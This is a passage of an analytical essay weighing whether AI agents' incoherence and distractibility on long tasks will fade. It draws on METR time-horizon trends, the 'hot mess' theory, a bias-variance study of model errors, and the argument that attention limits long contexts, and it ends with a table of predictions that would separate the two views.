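On the closing-gap view, training on long tasks rewards agents for resisting distraction and recovering from it. An agent that gets distracted and doesn't recover fails the task and earns no reward, so reinforcement learning favours staying on task even if nobody trains for it directly. Targeted training has already made small models less prone to several kinds of distraction.

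The best evidence that agents' incoherence will fade is the growth in METR's 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at under five hours. Between 2019 and 2025, the doubling time was about seven months (METR, 2026).

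A simple model shows what this growth implies. If an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work, its chance of finishing a task of T hours is e^(−λT), so

50% horizon = ln(2) / λ

The rate of failures the agent doesn't recover from, λ, is about 0.14 per hour at Opus 4.5's horizon and 0.017 at a 40-hour horizon, about an eighth as much. Because λ includes these failures whatever their cause, distraction can't cause them more often than that on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates and real failure rates aren't constant.

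Reliability has improved too. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Mythos Preview belongs to a more capable class, but the ninefold increase weakens the case that reliability is falling behind.

### What time horizons leave out

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the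 human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's tasks also contain few outside distractions. They are self-contained, and computers can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own caveats that very few of the tasks punish mistakes and that none involve other agents. The horizons are therefore better evidence of whether agents recover from their own errors than of whether they resist pop-ups or stray instructions.

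Agents do worse at real work than on benchmarks, though they are improving there too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

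A short 80% horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is erratic. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running models. An agent that always succeeded at three-quarters of its tasks and always failed at the rest would be consistent, but it would never reach 80%.

Repeated runs of the same task are a better test of consistency. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was therefore consistent on most tasks near its time horizon, although METR runs each task only six times, which can hide occasional failures.

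### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he had four people list 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five others ranked them all by intelligence, and six ranked them by how well a single fixed goal could explain their behaviour. All the participants were scientists or doctoral students he knew. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

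The survey measures opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what a crow is doing. He presents the results as a pilot study and says the pattern might break down if sufficiently intelligent systems learn to make themselves more coherent.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

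Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the theory on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right result, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

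Suppose an agent passes a single pass-or-fail test with probability p. Its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error, so it equals p, the agent's success rate.

| Success rate | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
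| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

An agent that fails once in a hundred attempts therefore counts as more incoherent than one that fails half the time. The measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. The critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* also objects that, by this definition, a nearly perfect model can be highly incoherent while a rock is perfectly coherent.

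When some tasks are much harder than others, variance can be a small share of total error. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of METR's tasks where its results were mixed, variance would account for only a sixth of its total error across all three groups of tasks.

### What happens with length, size and difficulty

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

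As with the earlier studies of reasoning length, this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the errors. When models had larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone were the cause, it should have risen.

In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both. Error-incoherence can rise even as variance falls, because it measures variance as a share of total error. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and its variance falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the variance share rises from 20% to 33%. The results are therefore better evidence that the mix of errors changes with size than that incoherence will last. They also compare sizes within one generation,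 not successive releases.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. The models seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

One explanation, which Hägele and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is that random errors build up over a run unless something corrects them. If each step adds an independent error with variance v, the total variance after 100 steps is 100v. If the agent also removes a tenth of its accumulated error at each step, the variance levels off at v / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5v. Whether incoherence lasts may therefore depend on how well agents learn to correct themselves.

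Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't use this correction for actions such as booking a train.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason not to expect models to become more coherent automatically as they become more capable. They tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, at successive stages of its training. As the model became more accurate during its initial training, irrelevant text also changed its answers more. Two later stages, which trained it to follow instructions and to give the answers people prefer, made its answers even less stable. How unstable they became depended partly on the training data, so developers may be able to reduce the effect.

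### Is attention the limit?

In *Context rot*, a November 2025 essay with the same title as Chroma's report, Timothy B. Lee argued that the problem lies in the attention mechanism. Because attention covers every earlier token, a session ten times longer takes about a hundred times as much computing. Lee's analogy is a writer who can't write a coherent essay because he can't stop thinking about old breakfasts, breakups and thousands of other topics. Lee thought that removing unnecessary text would ease the problem but not solve it, and he expected progress on long tasks to run into this limit relatively soon.

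The 2026 results count against that timing. METR's horizons kept doubling, and GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on MRCR at up to a million tokens. Lee's point about the computation required still applies to ordinary attention, and even Claude Mythos 5 did worse on graph searches at a million tokens than at 256,000. But researchers have already modified attention to reduce dilution, so the limits of today's attention may not constrain agents permanently.

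Agents can also work beyond a single context window. The newsletter Latent.Space reports that, in early testing, GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one agent's thread. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and such totals often count the same text each time the model rereads it. If the thread did outgrow the context window, the harness must also have helped keep the agent coherent.

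### People are distractible too

People often get distracted, yet they pursue goals over years. A doctoral student can spend an afternoon on her phone and still finish her thesis, because deadlines, notes and a supervisor bring her back to it. The earlier derail-and-recover calculation showed that frequent lapses do little damage when recovery is quick and the harm is reversible.

An agent can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effective ability is roughly total ability multiplied by the share an agent applies coherently. If total ability doubles from 10 to 20 while the coherent share falls from 80% to 60%, effective ability rises from 8 to 12. For this reason, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

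People can pursue long-term goals despite getting distracted, but that doesn't mean agents will manage equally well. A person who forgets a task for an afternoon usually still wants it done the next morning. An agent's task may exist only as text in its context or notes, and a bad summary can remove it.

### What each view predicts

| Test | Closing-gap view | Lasting-incoherence view |
|---|---|---|
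| Same distractor, successive releases | The drop in score shrinks towards zero, even with hard negatives | The drop shrinks for easy distractors but levels off for difficult ones |
| Harder tasks, same model | More failures, mainly from lack of ability | More failures, with results that vary more between runs |
| Recovery | Improves even when nothing signals an error | Improves for clear errors, but unnoticed ones keep building up |
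| No special harness | Models need less and less help to stay on task | Models still need outside correction on the longest tasks |

Several of these tests can distinguish between the two views only if the tests are hard enough. Under both views, new models can reach near-perfect scores on easy tests, so GPT-6 Astra's retrieval scores fit either one. Both views also predict that a given model will fail more often on harder tasks.

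A fairer comparison would match models by success rate. Suppose an older model finishes half of a set of two-hour tasks and a newer one finishes half of a set of 40-hour tasks. On the closing-gap view, the newer model's results should vary no more between runs of the same task than the older model's. On the lasting-incoherence view, they should vary more, because a longer task gives random errors more time to build up. A rising variance share wouldn't be enough to support the second view, since that share can rise because consistent errors are disappearing faster than random ones.

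On recovery, the two views differ most about errors that produce no warning. On both views, agents should get better at responding to clear error messages, so progress there doesn't help decide between them.

The gap between harnesses is also hard to interpret. On ARC-AGI-3, it shrank from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra already scored near the maximum in the adapted setup, so almost any gain in the standard setup would have narrowed the gap. Much of the gap also reflects lost memory, which would hold back even a perfectly coherent agent.
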